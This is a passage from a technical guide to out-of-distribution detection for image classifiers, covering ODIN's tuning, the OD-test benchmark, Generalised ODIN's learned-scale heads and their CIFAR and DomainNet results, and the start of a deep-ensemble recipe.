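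Scores at T = 1,000 are so close together that rounding can damage the ranking. Liang's code searches for thresholds only between 0.1 and 0.12 for CIFAR-10, and between 0.01 and 0.0104 for CIFAR-100. Anyone who reuses it with another temperature or number of classes has to change these limits, or the search may miss the right threshold. The 16-bit numbers that many systems use to save memory can represent only about 50 different values across the whole CIFAR-100 range, so many inputs would be tied. Calculating the final score with 32-bit numbers largely avoids this. The last softmax can also be replaced with the top logit minus the mean logit of the perturbed input, which gives almost the same ranking at T = 1,000 without squeezing the scores together.

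## Choosing ODIN's settings with and without outlier examples

ODIN's results depend on the temperature T and the perturbation size ε. Liang and colleagues chose both using images from the same OOD collections on which they then tested the detector. People running a real system can rarely do this, because they don't know in advance which OOD inputs will arrive. They can instead tune on other outliers and hope the settings carry over, or tune on in-distribution images alone.

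### The original tuning and its results

Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 random images from each OOD collection. On these they tried ten temperatures (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000) with 21 values of ε, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.004. They kept whichever of the 210 combinations gave the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the rest of the collection. A classifier tested on seven collections could therefore end up with seven different detectors, each used only on the kind of image it was tuned for. (Some of the settings they list for the Wide ResNet, such as 0.0005 and 0.0011, fall between the 21 values, so they must have searched more finely in places.)

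With settings chosen this way, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped TinyImageNet images for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. It left many more errors on CIFAR-100.

| OOD images | DenseNet: softmax score | DenseNet: ODIN | DenseNet: best ε | Wide ResNet: softmax score | Wide ResNet: ODIN | Wide ResNet: best ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% | 0.0020 | 66.6% | 43.9% | 0.0026 |
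| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% | 0.0022 | 79.2% | 55.9% | 0.0024 |
| LSUN, cropped | 69.4% | 17.6% | 0.0038 | 74.0% | 39.6% | 0.0038 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 83.3% | 44.0% | 0.0018 | 82.2% | 56.5% | 0.0026 |
| iSUN | 84.8% | 49.5% | 0.0020 | 82.7% | 57.3% | 0.0026 |
| Uniform noise | 88.3% | 0.5% | 0.0024 | 98.2% | 0.1% | 0.0032 |

Shrunk images are harder to detect than cropped ones. Liang and colleagues measured how far each collection is from CIFAR-100 using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of images. The distance was 0.41 and 0.43 for the two cropped collections, but only 0.09 to 0.12 for the shrunk ones. They suggest that a shrunk photograph keeps its overall composition, as a CIFAR image does, while a crop shows only part of the scene.

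The 20 CIFAR-100 classes held out as outliers were even closer to the 80 training classes, at 0.057. ODIN helped the Wide ResNet as little here as it had helped the DenseNet, lowering FPR95 only from 80.4% to 78.3%. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, FPR95 fell from 81.8% to 81.4%. Better tuning is unlikely to fix this, because the search in the test with 20 held-out classes used examples of the same kind of images ODIN was meant to detect, and the best of the 210 combinations still missed about four in five.

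### Whether the choice of outliers matters

One objection to tuning ODIN on outliers is that anyone who already had examples of the unfamiliar inputs would have an easier problem. Hsu and colleagues point out that the space of possible images is too large for any sample of outliers to cover, so the choice of sample can bias the detector. Liang and colleagues, however, write that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant", and refer to an appendix in which they tuned ODIN on one collection and tested it on the others. They carried over only T and ε from the tuning images, and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, which requires no outliers.

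For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven collections led to the same settings, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014. Tuning on the seventh, cropped LSUN, led to ε = 0 and roughly doubled FPR95 on shrunk TinyImageNet images.

The Wide ResNet's settings varied more, but tuning on a different collection from the test images usually raised FPR95 only slightly. Tuning on pure noise gave an FPR95 of 27.9% on shrunk TinyImageNet images, compared with 25.5% when the tuning images came from the same collection. The difference was larger on cropped LSUN images, at 29.7% compared with 21.8%. Even with settings tuned on a different collection, ODIN outperformed the softmax score on every collection for both networks.

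This is decent evidence for the reply, but only for CIFAR-10 classifiers and fairly easy outliers. Four of the five photographic collections are cropped or shrunken images from two sources. The appendix omits the held-out classes, for which the best temperature was 1 instead of 1,000. It also omits CIFAR-100, where the DenseNet's best ε for photographs ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038.

Settings that work for one classifier may not work for another, even a similar one. For the Wide ResNet trained on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the best ε was between 0.0024 and 0.0038. When Liang and colleagues trained the same architecture on 80 of those classes, the best ε for the same collections was 0.0002 or 0.0004. The DenseNet's best values hardly changed. Tuning ODIN again after retraining a classifier is therefore safer than keeping the old ε.

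The danger is greater for methods that train on outliers. In one experiment, *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give all classes equal probability on SVHN street numbers. FPR95 fell from 86.3% to 0.2% on street numbers but rose from 86.4% to 90.1% on TinyImageNet. But for a street-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, FPR95 on TinyImageNet fell from 51% to 0%.

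ODIN has only two settings to fit, so it can't overfit nearly as badly as a network with millions of weights. The contrast suggests that varied photographs are better for tuning than a narrow collection such as street numbers, although telling photographs from digits is also an easier task.

### A test with separate tuning and test outliers

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) presents a benchmark built around this problem. Its procedure, OD-test, uses three data sets at a time.

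1. Train a classifier on the first data set.
2. Choose the detector's settings and threshold to separate held-out images of the first data set from a second one.
3. Measure how accurately the detector separates new images of the first data set from a third one, which played no part in the tuning.

They repeated this for every compatible combination of their data sets, which gave 308 experiments per method. The data sets ranged from small grey images of digits and clothing to colour images from CIFAR, TinyImageNet and STL10 (96 by 96 pixels). Familiar and unfamiliar images counted equally, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

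As a control, Shafaei and colleagues trained an ordinary two-class network to tell the first data set from the second. It was almost perfect on new images from those two, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third. More generally, testing with only two data sets most overstated the performance of the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers.

ODIN came first, and its lead was most consistent on the larger and more varied images. Deep ensembles of five networks did worse than MC-Dropout, which averages several runs of a single network with random units switched off, and than a method that compares an image's raw pixels with those of its nearest training image. ODIN's average accuracy on the harder images was below 80%, and Shafaei and colleagues gave a range of 60% to 78% for the methods as a group.

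These accuracies are on a different scale from FPR95. A detector with an FPR95 of 4.3% accepts 95% of familiar images and 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, so its accuracy is (95 + 95.7)/2, or about 95%. With an FPR95 of 44.3%, as for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and shrunk TinyImageNet, accuracy is about 75%. ODIN's result in OD-test is therefore similar to its original results on CIFAR-100 and well below those on CIFAR-10.

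OD-test doesn't show how much of the loss comes from a poor choice of T and ε, because the threshold also depends on the tuning outliers. If those outliers are noise images that all score far below the familiar ones, any threshold in the gap separates the two groups perfectly, so tuning can't determine which threshold would work for harder images. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the threshold on familiar images. Some of the classifiers in OD-test were also weak, including one network for TinyImageNet that correctly classified only 70% of its training images.

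The ranking of ODIN above deep ensembles also needs some caution, because the outliers could be used to tune three numbers for ODIN (T, ε and the threshold) but only the threshold for the ensemble. The ranking holds for someone who has outliers to tune on, but it is weaker evidence of how the two methods compare without them.

### Choosing ε from familiar images alone

Hsu and colleagues propose a way to tune ODIN without outliers. They fix T at 1,000 because Liang and colleagues had found little benefit from going higher. They try six values of ε (0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08) on a validation set of familiar images and keep the value that gives the highest total score after the perturbation.

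ε* = the ε that maximises Σ S(x̃; 1000), summed over the familiar validation images x

This requires no class labels and gives a single ε for every kind of outlier. The six values are far apart, so the best of them may be too large, and Hsu and colleagues suggest halving it as a precaution. They do not say whether ε is in pixel or normalised units, which differ by a factor of about four.

The rule relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that the perturbation raises the scores of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. An ε that raises familiar inputs' scores a lot should therefore also widen the gap. However, the rule doesn't use the scores of unfamiliar inputs, which may rise just as much. In this invented example, each score is the top logit minus the mean logit, which ranks inputs almost the same way as the softmax score at T = 1,000.

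| ε | Mean familiar score | Mean unfamiliar score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.0025 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.005 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 13.1 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.02 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 0.4 |

The familiar score peaks at ε = 0.01, so the rule selects that value, even though the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores is smaller there than with no perturbation. By that point the familiar scores are levelling off, while the unfamiliar scores are still rising. Halving ε to 0.005 recovers most of the benefit in this case.

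Halving doesn't help when the best ε is zero, as it was for cropped LSUN images on CIFAR-10. Adding zero to the list of candidates wouldn't help either, because a small enough step along the gradient raises the score of practically every image, so some positive ε will always do better than zero on this criterion.

### Tuned and untuned results compared

The table below gives FPR95 for DenseNets, calculated from Hsu and colleagues' figures. The last column shows ODIN tuned on outliers from the test collection.

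| Training data | OOD images | Softmax score | ODIN* | Tuned ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 52.6% | 48.1% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 43.7% | 40.8% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5% | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 77.7% | 40.6% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunk | 76.3% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1% | 64.7% | 29.4% |

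On CIFAR-10, tuning on outliers appears to improve ODIN's results by about 40 percentage points, and without it ODIN is hardly better than the softmax score. The small advantage of ODIN* over the softmax score may be due to chance. On shrunk TinyImageNet images, the advantage was 4.5 points, but the standard deviation of the ODIN* result across three training runs was 16 points.

On CIFAR-100, ODIN* beats the tuned version on two of the three collections, TinyImageNet and LSUN, even though it uses less information. The most likely explanation is that the comparison isn't controlled. Hsu and colleagues trained their own networks for the ODIN* column but copied the tuned column from a 2018 paper by Kimin Lee and colleagues, which used the same architecture. Liang and colleagues had reported 44.3% and 44.0% for tuned ODIN with that architecture on these two collections, rather than 57.4% and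 58.8%. Against those earlier figures, the lead of ODIN* shrinks from 17 to 4 points on TinyImageNet and from 23 to 8 on LSUN.

ODIN* compares less well on CIFAR-10 when measured by AUROC. The DenseNet's AUROC was lower with ODIN* than with the softmax score on most image collections. The ResNet-34's was lower on all six, and fell from 87.7% to 63.9% on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-34's AUROC was higher with ODIN* on all six.

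The list of candidate values may explain this difference between the two data sets. Its smallest value, 0.0025, is larger than the highest ε that Liang and colleagues found best for a CIFAR-10 network, 0.0016. For CIFAR-100, their best values ranged from 0.0014 to 0.0038, so 0.0025 is about right. This is only a guess, since Hsu and colleagues don't report which ε the rule selected and may have used different units. They tested the rule by switching the perturbation on and off, but only on CIFAR-100, where the rule works well.

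Without outlier examples, the safer choice is T = 1,000 and ε = 0. This gives up the benefit of the perturbation but avoids the risk of making it too large. In Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, temperature scaling alone beat the softmax score on all five photo datasets for both the DenseNet and the Wide ResNet.

### A tuning procedure

With some outliers available, the following procedure makes overfitting easier to notice.

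1. Measure FPR95 and AUROC for the softmax score, and for ODIN with T = 1,000 and ε = 0. The tuned detector has to beat both.
2. Collect at least four kinds of outlier, as different from each other as possible, and include some that resemble the training classes. Shafaei and colleagues likewise recommend the greatest variety available. About 1,000 images of each kind should be enough, since Liang and colleagues found that FPR95 settled once they had that many.
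3. Put one kind aside for a final test.
4. Try temperatures of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with ε from 0 to 0.004 in pixel units in steps of 0.0002. For each combination, set the threshold on familiar validation images and record the results separately for each kind of outlier.
5. Choose the combination with the lowest average FPR95, and check that AUROC hasn't fallen. The two measures can favour different settings. Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, got their best AUROC with a perturbation and their best FPR95 without one, though on different networks.
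6. Repeat the choice several times, leaving out a different kind of outlier each time, and test on the kind left out.
7. Test the final settings once on the kind put aside in step 3.

Holding out a few training classes provides outliers that resemble the remaining classes, but it requires training a second classifier without the held-out classes. The Wide ResNet results show that the second classifier's best ε may be quite different from that of the classifier in use.

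The clearest sign of overfitting is that the tuned detector does worse on a left-out kind of outlier than ODIN with ε = 0. This happens with cropped LSUN images for the DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where the ε that suits the other photographic collections makes detection worse. That loss may be acceptable, because ODIN still does far better on these images than the softmax score, and the perturbation helps on the other four collections. If several left-out kinds got worse, it would be better to drop the perturbation.

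A high FPR95 on a left-out kind isn't enough to show overfitting, since some outliers are hard to detect with any settings. The useful comparison is with the best FPR95 that tuning on that kind could have achieved. It is also a warning sign if the best ε differs widely between kinds, or if changing ε by 0.0002 changes the results a lot. If the best value lies at the end of the range, the search should go further. Very good results on noise don't show that the detector will work well on photographs. The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 let through 0.5% of uniform noise images but 44.3% of shrunk TinyImageNet photographs.

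## Generalised ODIN: training a classifier with a learned scale

Generalised ODIN has less to tune than ODIN because its temperature is part of the classifier. Hsu and colleagues replace the last layer with one that divides the class scores by a scale, which the network learns to calculate for each input. This requires training a new classifier, so the method isn't post-hoc. Generalised ODIN can also use ODIN's input perturbation, with ε chosen using only familiar images.

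### How a confident answer can hide an unfamiliar input

An ordinary classifier has no option for "none of these", so its probabilities take for granted that the input is in-distribution. Hsu and colleagues make this assumption explicit. For an input x and a class y,

p(y | in, x) = p(y, in | x) / p(in | x)

The softmax estimates the left side, the probability of class y given that x is in-distribution. On the right, p(y, in | x) is the probability that x is in-distribution and belongs to class y, and p(in | x) is the probability that x is in-distribution.

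In the paper's example, an OOD image has a joint probability of 0.09 for its best class and a probability of 0.1 of being in-distribution. Either number would be a good reason to reject the image, but 0.09 divided by 0.1 is 0.9, so the classifier looks confident. An in-distribution image with probabilities of 0.855 and 0.95 would get the same 0.9.

The two numbers on the right would therefore make better detection scores than their quotient. A network could learn them directly from images labelled as in-distribution or OOD, but Hsu and colleagues want to train without OOD images. They instead build the division into the classifier, with a separate part of the network for each number, and call this approach decomposed confidence, or DeConf.

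### Building the head

The head is the last part of the network. It turns the features f(x), which are the outputs of the second-to-last layer, into logits. In Generalised ODIN, the logit of class i is hᵢ(x)/g(x), where g is the same for all classes.

g(x) = σ(BN(w_g · f(x) + b_g))

Here w_g and b_g are the weights and bias of a linear layer. BN is batch normalisation, an optional step that shifts and scales values to a standard mean and spread. The sigmoid σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

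Hsu and colleagues test three versions of h, each with a learned weight vector wᵢ for every class.

| Version | Class score hᵢ(x) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeConf-I | wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ | Inner product, as in an ordinary classifier |
| DeConf-E | −‖f(x) − wᵢ‖² | Negative squared Euclidean distance |
| DeConf-C | wᵢ · f(x) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖f(x)‖) | Cosine of the angle between features and weights |

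The inner-product version with g fixed at 1 is an ordinary classifier.

Training applies the softmax to the quotients and minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Hsu and colleagues train their ResNets for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 128. They start with a learning rate of 0.1 and divide it by ten at both the halfway and three-quarter points. They apply weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, to all of the network except the weights in h, because those act as class centres.

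At test time, the classifier predicts the class with the largest hᵢ. Dividing by g wouldn't change the order, since g is positive and the same for every class. The detection score is either the largest hᵢ or g. The detectors that use the largest hᵢ are called DeConf-I, DeConf-E and DeConf-C.

The invented example below has a DeConf-C head with three classes.

| | Familiar cat | Unfamiliar animal |
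|---|---|---|
| Cosines for cat, dog and truck | 0.80, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.32, 0.12, 0.04 |
| Scale g | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Logits h/g | 3.2, 1.2, 0.4 | 3.2, 1.2, 0.4 |
| Softmax score | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Largest h | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The softmax score can't separate these two inputs, but the largest h and g both can.

In this head, g acts as the temperature T, but its value varies by input. Since g is below 1, it sharpens the probabilities, while ODIN's temperature of 1,000 flattens them. Despite this difference, both methods score inputs by something close to the raw class scores. ODIN makes T so large that the softmax is almost linear, and DeConf leaves out the division and the softmax after training.

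### Whether h and g become the two probabilities

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the quotients hᵢ/g. Both columns in the example have the same logits, so they have the same loss for the same correct label. Multiplying every hᵢ and g by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, even if that number differs between inputs. Hsu and colleagues concede that without labels for in-distribution and OOD data there is "no principled way" to learn the two probabilities.

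The head also differs from the identity in form. True joint probabilities sum over the classes to p(in | x), so dividing them by p(in | x) would give values that already sum to 1 and need no softmax. The scores in DeConf-E are never positive, so they can't be probabilities.

Hsu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless tends to split the quotient as intended. The network can reduce the loss by raising h for the correct class or by lowering g. A typical training image easily reaches a high h, so there is little need to lower g. For an unusual image, h stays lower, so the network has to lower g to make the logits large. Unusual images should therefore have a low h and a low g.

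The slope of the loss L with respect to g supports part of this argument.

∂L/∂g = (h_correct − Σ pᵢhᵢ) / g²

The sum is the average class score, weighted by the softmax probabilities pᵢ. When the correct class has nearly all the probability, the difference in the brackets is close to zero and g barely changes. When the correct class leads by less, the difference is positive and training lowers g, as Hsu and colleagues expect. But when the classifier gives a wrong class most of the probability, the difference is negative and training raises g. An ambiguous or mislabelled photograph can therefore end up with a low h and a high g. The loss is also computed only on training images, so it doesn't directly constrain h or g for other inputs.

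To test whether h and g are lower on OOD inputs, Hsu and colleagues measured the AUROC of each on its own for a ResNet-34, without input perturbation. The table averages their results over eight OOD datasets, two of which are noise.

| Training data | Version | g fixed at 1 | Score: largest h | Score: g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DeConf-I | 89.3% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeConf-E | 91.7% | 98.1% | 95.4% |
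| CIFAR-10 | DeConf-C | 75.4% | 97.9% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | DeConf-I | 72.5% | 72.3% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | DeConf-E | 76.8% | 95.1% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | DeConf-C | 57.0% | 94.2% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with dropout | DeConf-I | 78.1% | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100, with dropout | DeConf-E | 77.8% | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100, with dropout | DeConf-C | 66.6% | 84.8% | 71.6% |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the argument well. Hsu and colleagues also plotted the features of a CIFAR-10 network with the inner-product head. High values of h and g clustered within each class, while many OOD images had high logits.

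On CIFAR-100 the argument fails for g. With DeConf-C, g had an AUROC of 98% to 99% on noise but only 36% to 54% on the six image collections. A figure below 50% means that g was usually higher for the unfamiliar image, whereas an estimate of p(in | x) should be lower. The largest h is the safer score. It still works well in the Euclidean and cosine versions, so the detector is useful even where its probabilistic explanation fails.

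The inner-product version performed poorly on CIFAR-100 with either score. Its largest h was no better on average than an ordinary classifier's score, and on Gaussian noise its AUROC was 32%. Hsu and colleagues suspect overfitting. They retrained the network with dropout, which switched off a random 70% of the features entering the head at each training step, and the average AUROC of h rose from 72.3% to 85.1%. The same dropout made the Euclidean and cosine versions worse, perhaps because removing features disturbs the comparison with the class centres. Even with dropout, the inner-product version was about ten points behind the other two without it.

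Feature length may be part of the reason. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) writes each logit as the length of the features times the length of the class weights times the cosine of the angle between them. An inner product can be large just because the features are long, even if they point towards no class in particular, whereas the cosine doesn't depend on their length. Length can still be useful, since detectors that take magnitude into account did consistently well in the CIFAR-100 tests of *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024).

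### A nearly identical method with a different explanation

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) developed almost the same head at about the same time in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*. They multiply the cosines by a learned number s, while DeConf-C divides them by g.

s = exp(BN(w_s · f(x) + b_s))

DeConf's multiplier is 1/g = 1 + exp(−u), where u is the number that enters its sigmoid. The network can learn either sign for u, so this multiplier differs from Techapanurak and colleagues' only in the added 1. Techapanurak and colleagues use the largest cosine as the score and don't perturb the input, which leaves no detection settings to tune and makes the detector faster. A batch of 128 images took 0.08 seconds on a DenseNet, compared with 0.19 seconds for ODIN.

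Their results on CIFAR-100 nearly amount to an independent replication of DeConf-C. With the same DenseNet architecture, the scaled cosine had an AUROC of 97.8% on shrunk TinyImageNet images and 96.9% on SVHN. For DeConf-C*, which adds the perturbation, Hsu and colleagues report 98.6% and 95.9%.

Techapanurak and colleagues also tested the parts separately on a Wide ResNet, with shrunk TinyImageNet images as the OOD data. The table gives AUROC.

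| Class scores | Scale | Weight decay on last layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logits | None | Yes | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| Ordinary logits | Learned | Yes | 95.7% | 88.7% |
| Cosines | Fixed at 32 | Yes | 96.5% | 89.0% |
| Cosines | Fixed at 64 | Yes | 87.1% | 95.7% |
| Cosines | Learned | Yes | 95.2% | 91.3% |
| Cosines | Learned | No | 97.7% | 95.8% |

Adding a learned scale to ordinary logits helped a lot, even on CIFAR-100, where the similar DeConf-I had failed. The two setups use different networks and different formulas for the scale, so it's unclear which difference matters.

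The rows with fixed scales fit the probabilistic explanation poorly. A fixed scale doesn't depend on the input, so it can't estimate p(in | x), yet with the same weight decay the best fixed scale beat the learned one on both data sets. Much of the benefit seems to come from training cosines with a suitable scale, and the main advantage of learning the scale is that nobody has to search for a good value. The best fixed value was 32 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100, and using either value on the other data set lowered performance by seven to nine points.

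This also makes Hsu and colleagues' baseline, with g fixed at 1, too weak for the cosine version. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with 100 classes and no scale the softmax can't give any class a probability of more than 7%. Such a classifier can't fit its training labels properly, so its poor detection is weak evidence that the scale has to depend on the input.

Techapanurak and colleagues leave open why their method works. In their table, removing weight decay from the last layer raised AUROC by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100. A training script that applies weight decay to every layer would lose that gain without an error message.

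### Results on CIFAR

Hsu and colleagues compare DeConf-C* with the softmax score, ODIN* and Mahalanobis*. The Mahalanobis detector, which Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2018, measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for the features' normal spread. The starred version sums these distances over several layers with equal weights, so it needs no outliers for tuning. The table gives FPR95 for DenseNets.

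| Training data | OOD images | Softmax score | ODIN* | Mahalanobis* | DeConf-C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 50.0% | 52.2% | 18.8% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 52.6% | 48.1% | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 48.2% | 36.5% | 35.8% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 43.7% | 40.8% | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5% | 51.3% | 9.4% | 6.0% |
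| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 74.7% | 44.0% | 36.5% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 77.7% | 40.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, cropped | 77.0% | 47.0% | 68.4% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunk | 76.3% | 36.0% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 23.0% |

DeConf-C* has the lowest FPR95 in every row. It also beats the original Mahalanobis detector, which was tuned on outliers from each test collection, in five of Hsu and colleagues' six comparisons. The exception is SVHN with a CIFAR-100 classifier, where the tuned detector has an FPR95 of 17.5%.

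Which method performs best depends on the network. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 on shrunk TinyImageNet images was 23.5% for DeConf-C*, 17.4% for Mahalanobis* and 15.7% for DeConf-E*. Hsu and colleagues still prefer the cosine version, DeConf-C*, because it was the most robust across their tests.

Most of the improvement comes from the head. For the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC on the six image collections was 76.6% with the softmax score, 92.5% with DeConf-C and 95.0% with DeConf-C and the perturbation. The perturbation made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the average was 97.3% without it and 97.1% with it. The perturbation also requires extra passes through the network, so leaving it out is reasonable.

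Techapanurak and colleagues found that the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN test images in Liang and colleagues' published files have a black frame two pixels wide, which makes them easier to detect. When they removed the frame, ODIN's AUROC on cropped TinyImageNet images fell from 94.5% to 88.5% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. The scaled cosine's AUROC fell only from 97.9% to 97.3%, so the frame probably doesn't explain DeConf's results.

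### Training data and accuracy

Hsu and colleagues also trained classifiers on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images and on different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The Mahalanobis detector needed the fewest training images to work well, but the DeConf detectors generally outperformed it with plenty of data. DeConf-E* and DeConf-C* handled larger numbers of classes best. Network depth and type mattered much less than the amount of data and the number of classes.

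ODIN leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, but the DeConf head can reduce it. With DeConf-C, the accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 78.5% to 75.8% on CIFAR-100, but only from 95.2% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10. Techapanurak and colleagues saw a similar drop on CIFAR-100, from 81.0% to 78.5% for a Wide ResNet.

With dropout, the ResNet-34 with the DeConf-C head reached 77.2% on CIFAR-100, only one point below an ordinary network with the same dropout. But dropout lowered the detector's average AUROC by more than nine points, so it isn't worth using with this version. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping the ordinary network for classification and using the modified one only as a detector. This preserves accuracy but requires training, storing and running a second network.

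### New classes and new styles on DomainNet

Most of the OOD images in the CIFAR tests differ from the training images in both class and source, so we can't tell from them which difference the detector responds to. Hsu and colleagues separated the two differences with DomainNet, a collection of larger images in 345 classes and several styles. They used four styles: real (mostly photographs), sketch, infograph and quickdraw (simple line drawings).

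Split A has 173 of the classes, and split B has the other 172. The classifier is a ResNet-34 trained for 100 epochs on real-A, the real images of the classes in split A, at 224 by 224 pixels. Images in real-B show new classes in the familiar style, which is a semantic shift. Images in sketch-A show familiar classes in a new style, which is a non-semantic shift, and sketch-B combines both shifts. The table gives AUROC against real-A, averaged over three training runs.

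| OOD images | New class? | New style? | Softmax score | ODIN* | Mahalanobis* | DeConf-C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real-B | Yes | No | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| sketch-A | No | Yes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| sketch-B | Yes | Yes | 81.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 89.1% |
| infograph-A | No | Yes | 79.6% | 82.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| infograph-B | Yes | Yes | 82.1% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90.9% |
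| quickdraw-A | No | Yes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% |
| quickdraw-B | Yes | Yes | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 97.4% |
| Uniform noise | Yes | Yes | 54.7% | 75.6% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Gaussian noise | Yes | Yes | 71.3% | 95.5% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

DeConf-C* is the best detector on all six collections of sketches, infographics and drawings. On real-B, where only the classes are new, the plain softmax score beats it by more than five points. Mahalanobis* is close to chance on real-B, although it detects noise almost perfectly.

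DeConf-C* evidently responds much more to unfamiliar style than to unfamiliar classes. When the threshold accepts 95% of real-A, it rejects 37.5% of the sketches of classes the network was trained on, but only 14.0% of the real images of new classes. The softmax score rejects 20.1% of the same sketches and 15.3% of the same real images. DeConf-C* is therefore no better than the softmax score at rejecting new classes, and it rejects nearly twice as many sketches of familiar ones.

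One plausible reason is that a photograph of a new animal still has fur, grass and natural light, so its features may point in nearly the same direction as those of a known class. A line drawing lacks most of these cues whatever it depicts, so its largest cosine is lower.

This result is a success only if a detector should flag sketches of known classes. *COOkeD* (2025) treats such sketches as in-distribution. By that standard, the 84.5% on sketch-A is how often DeConf-C* ranks an acceptable sketch below a familiar photograph, so a lower figure would be better.

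The real-B result comes from one division of the classes and one network architecture, and the softmax score leads only in AUROC. FPR95 was 84.7% for the softmax score, 84.6% for ODIN* and 86.0% for DeConf-C*, so all three missed most inputs from the new classes. ODIN* and DeConf-C* also both use the input perturbation, which could explain part of their lower AUROC, but the DomainNet comparison doesn't include DeConf-C without it.

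*ImageNet-OOD* found the same tendency in other detectors, using new classes from the same source as the ImageNet training images. It tested nine detectors, but not DeConf. The modern ones were more sensitive to changes of style than to new classes, and were hardly better than the softmax score at detecting new classes.

### Independent tests and later use

Zhang and colleagues retrained Generalised ODIN with a ResNet-18 for their benchmark. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC for far-OOD images was 85.7%, compared with 77.8% for the softmax score. This confirms an improvement, but the AUROC is well below the figures above 95% that Hsu and colleagues report for DeConf-C* with a DenseNet. The two studies used different networks and mostly different test images. Zhang and colleagues also left out the shrunk LSUN and TinyImageNet images because obvious artefacts make them too easy to detect.

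They also list Hsu and colleagues among those who chose settings on test samples. This is only partly fair, because Hsu and colleagues used the same familiar validation images to choose ε and to measure detection, but used no outliers to choose ε. With only six candidate values, the resulting bias is probably small.

The results on ImageNet-200 were similar to those on DomainNet. Generalised ODIN had a higher AUROC than the softmax score for far-OOD images (92.3% compared with 90.1%) but a lower one for near-OOD images (77.3% compared with 83.3%). Its classification accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 86.4% for the ordinary network.

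The learned scale has also been used in object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one picture. As a baseline, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) replaces the detector's classification head with a DeConf-C head and trains it, so the scale and cosines apply to each detected object separately.

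## Building a deep ensemble and reading its uncertainty

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, called members, each with an ordinary last layer and trained from different random initial weights. The members should mostly agree on familiar inputs, but they can differ more on unfamiliar ones, where the training data didn't determine the answer.

An existing classifier can serve as one of the members, but the method still isn't post-hoc, because somebody has to train the others.

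### The recipe

For classification, the procedure of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues has five steps.

1. Choose a network and a loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy.
2. Create M copies of the network, each with its own random starting weights. The default is M = 5.
3. Train every copy on the full training set, shuffled differently for each. The copies don't interact, so they can train in parallel.
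4. Optionally, add adversarial examples to the training data.
5. At test time, run the input through all M networks and average their probabilities.

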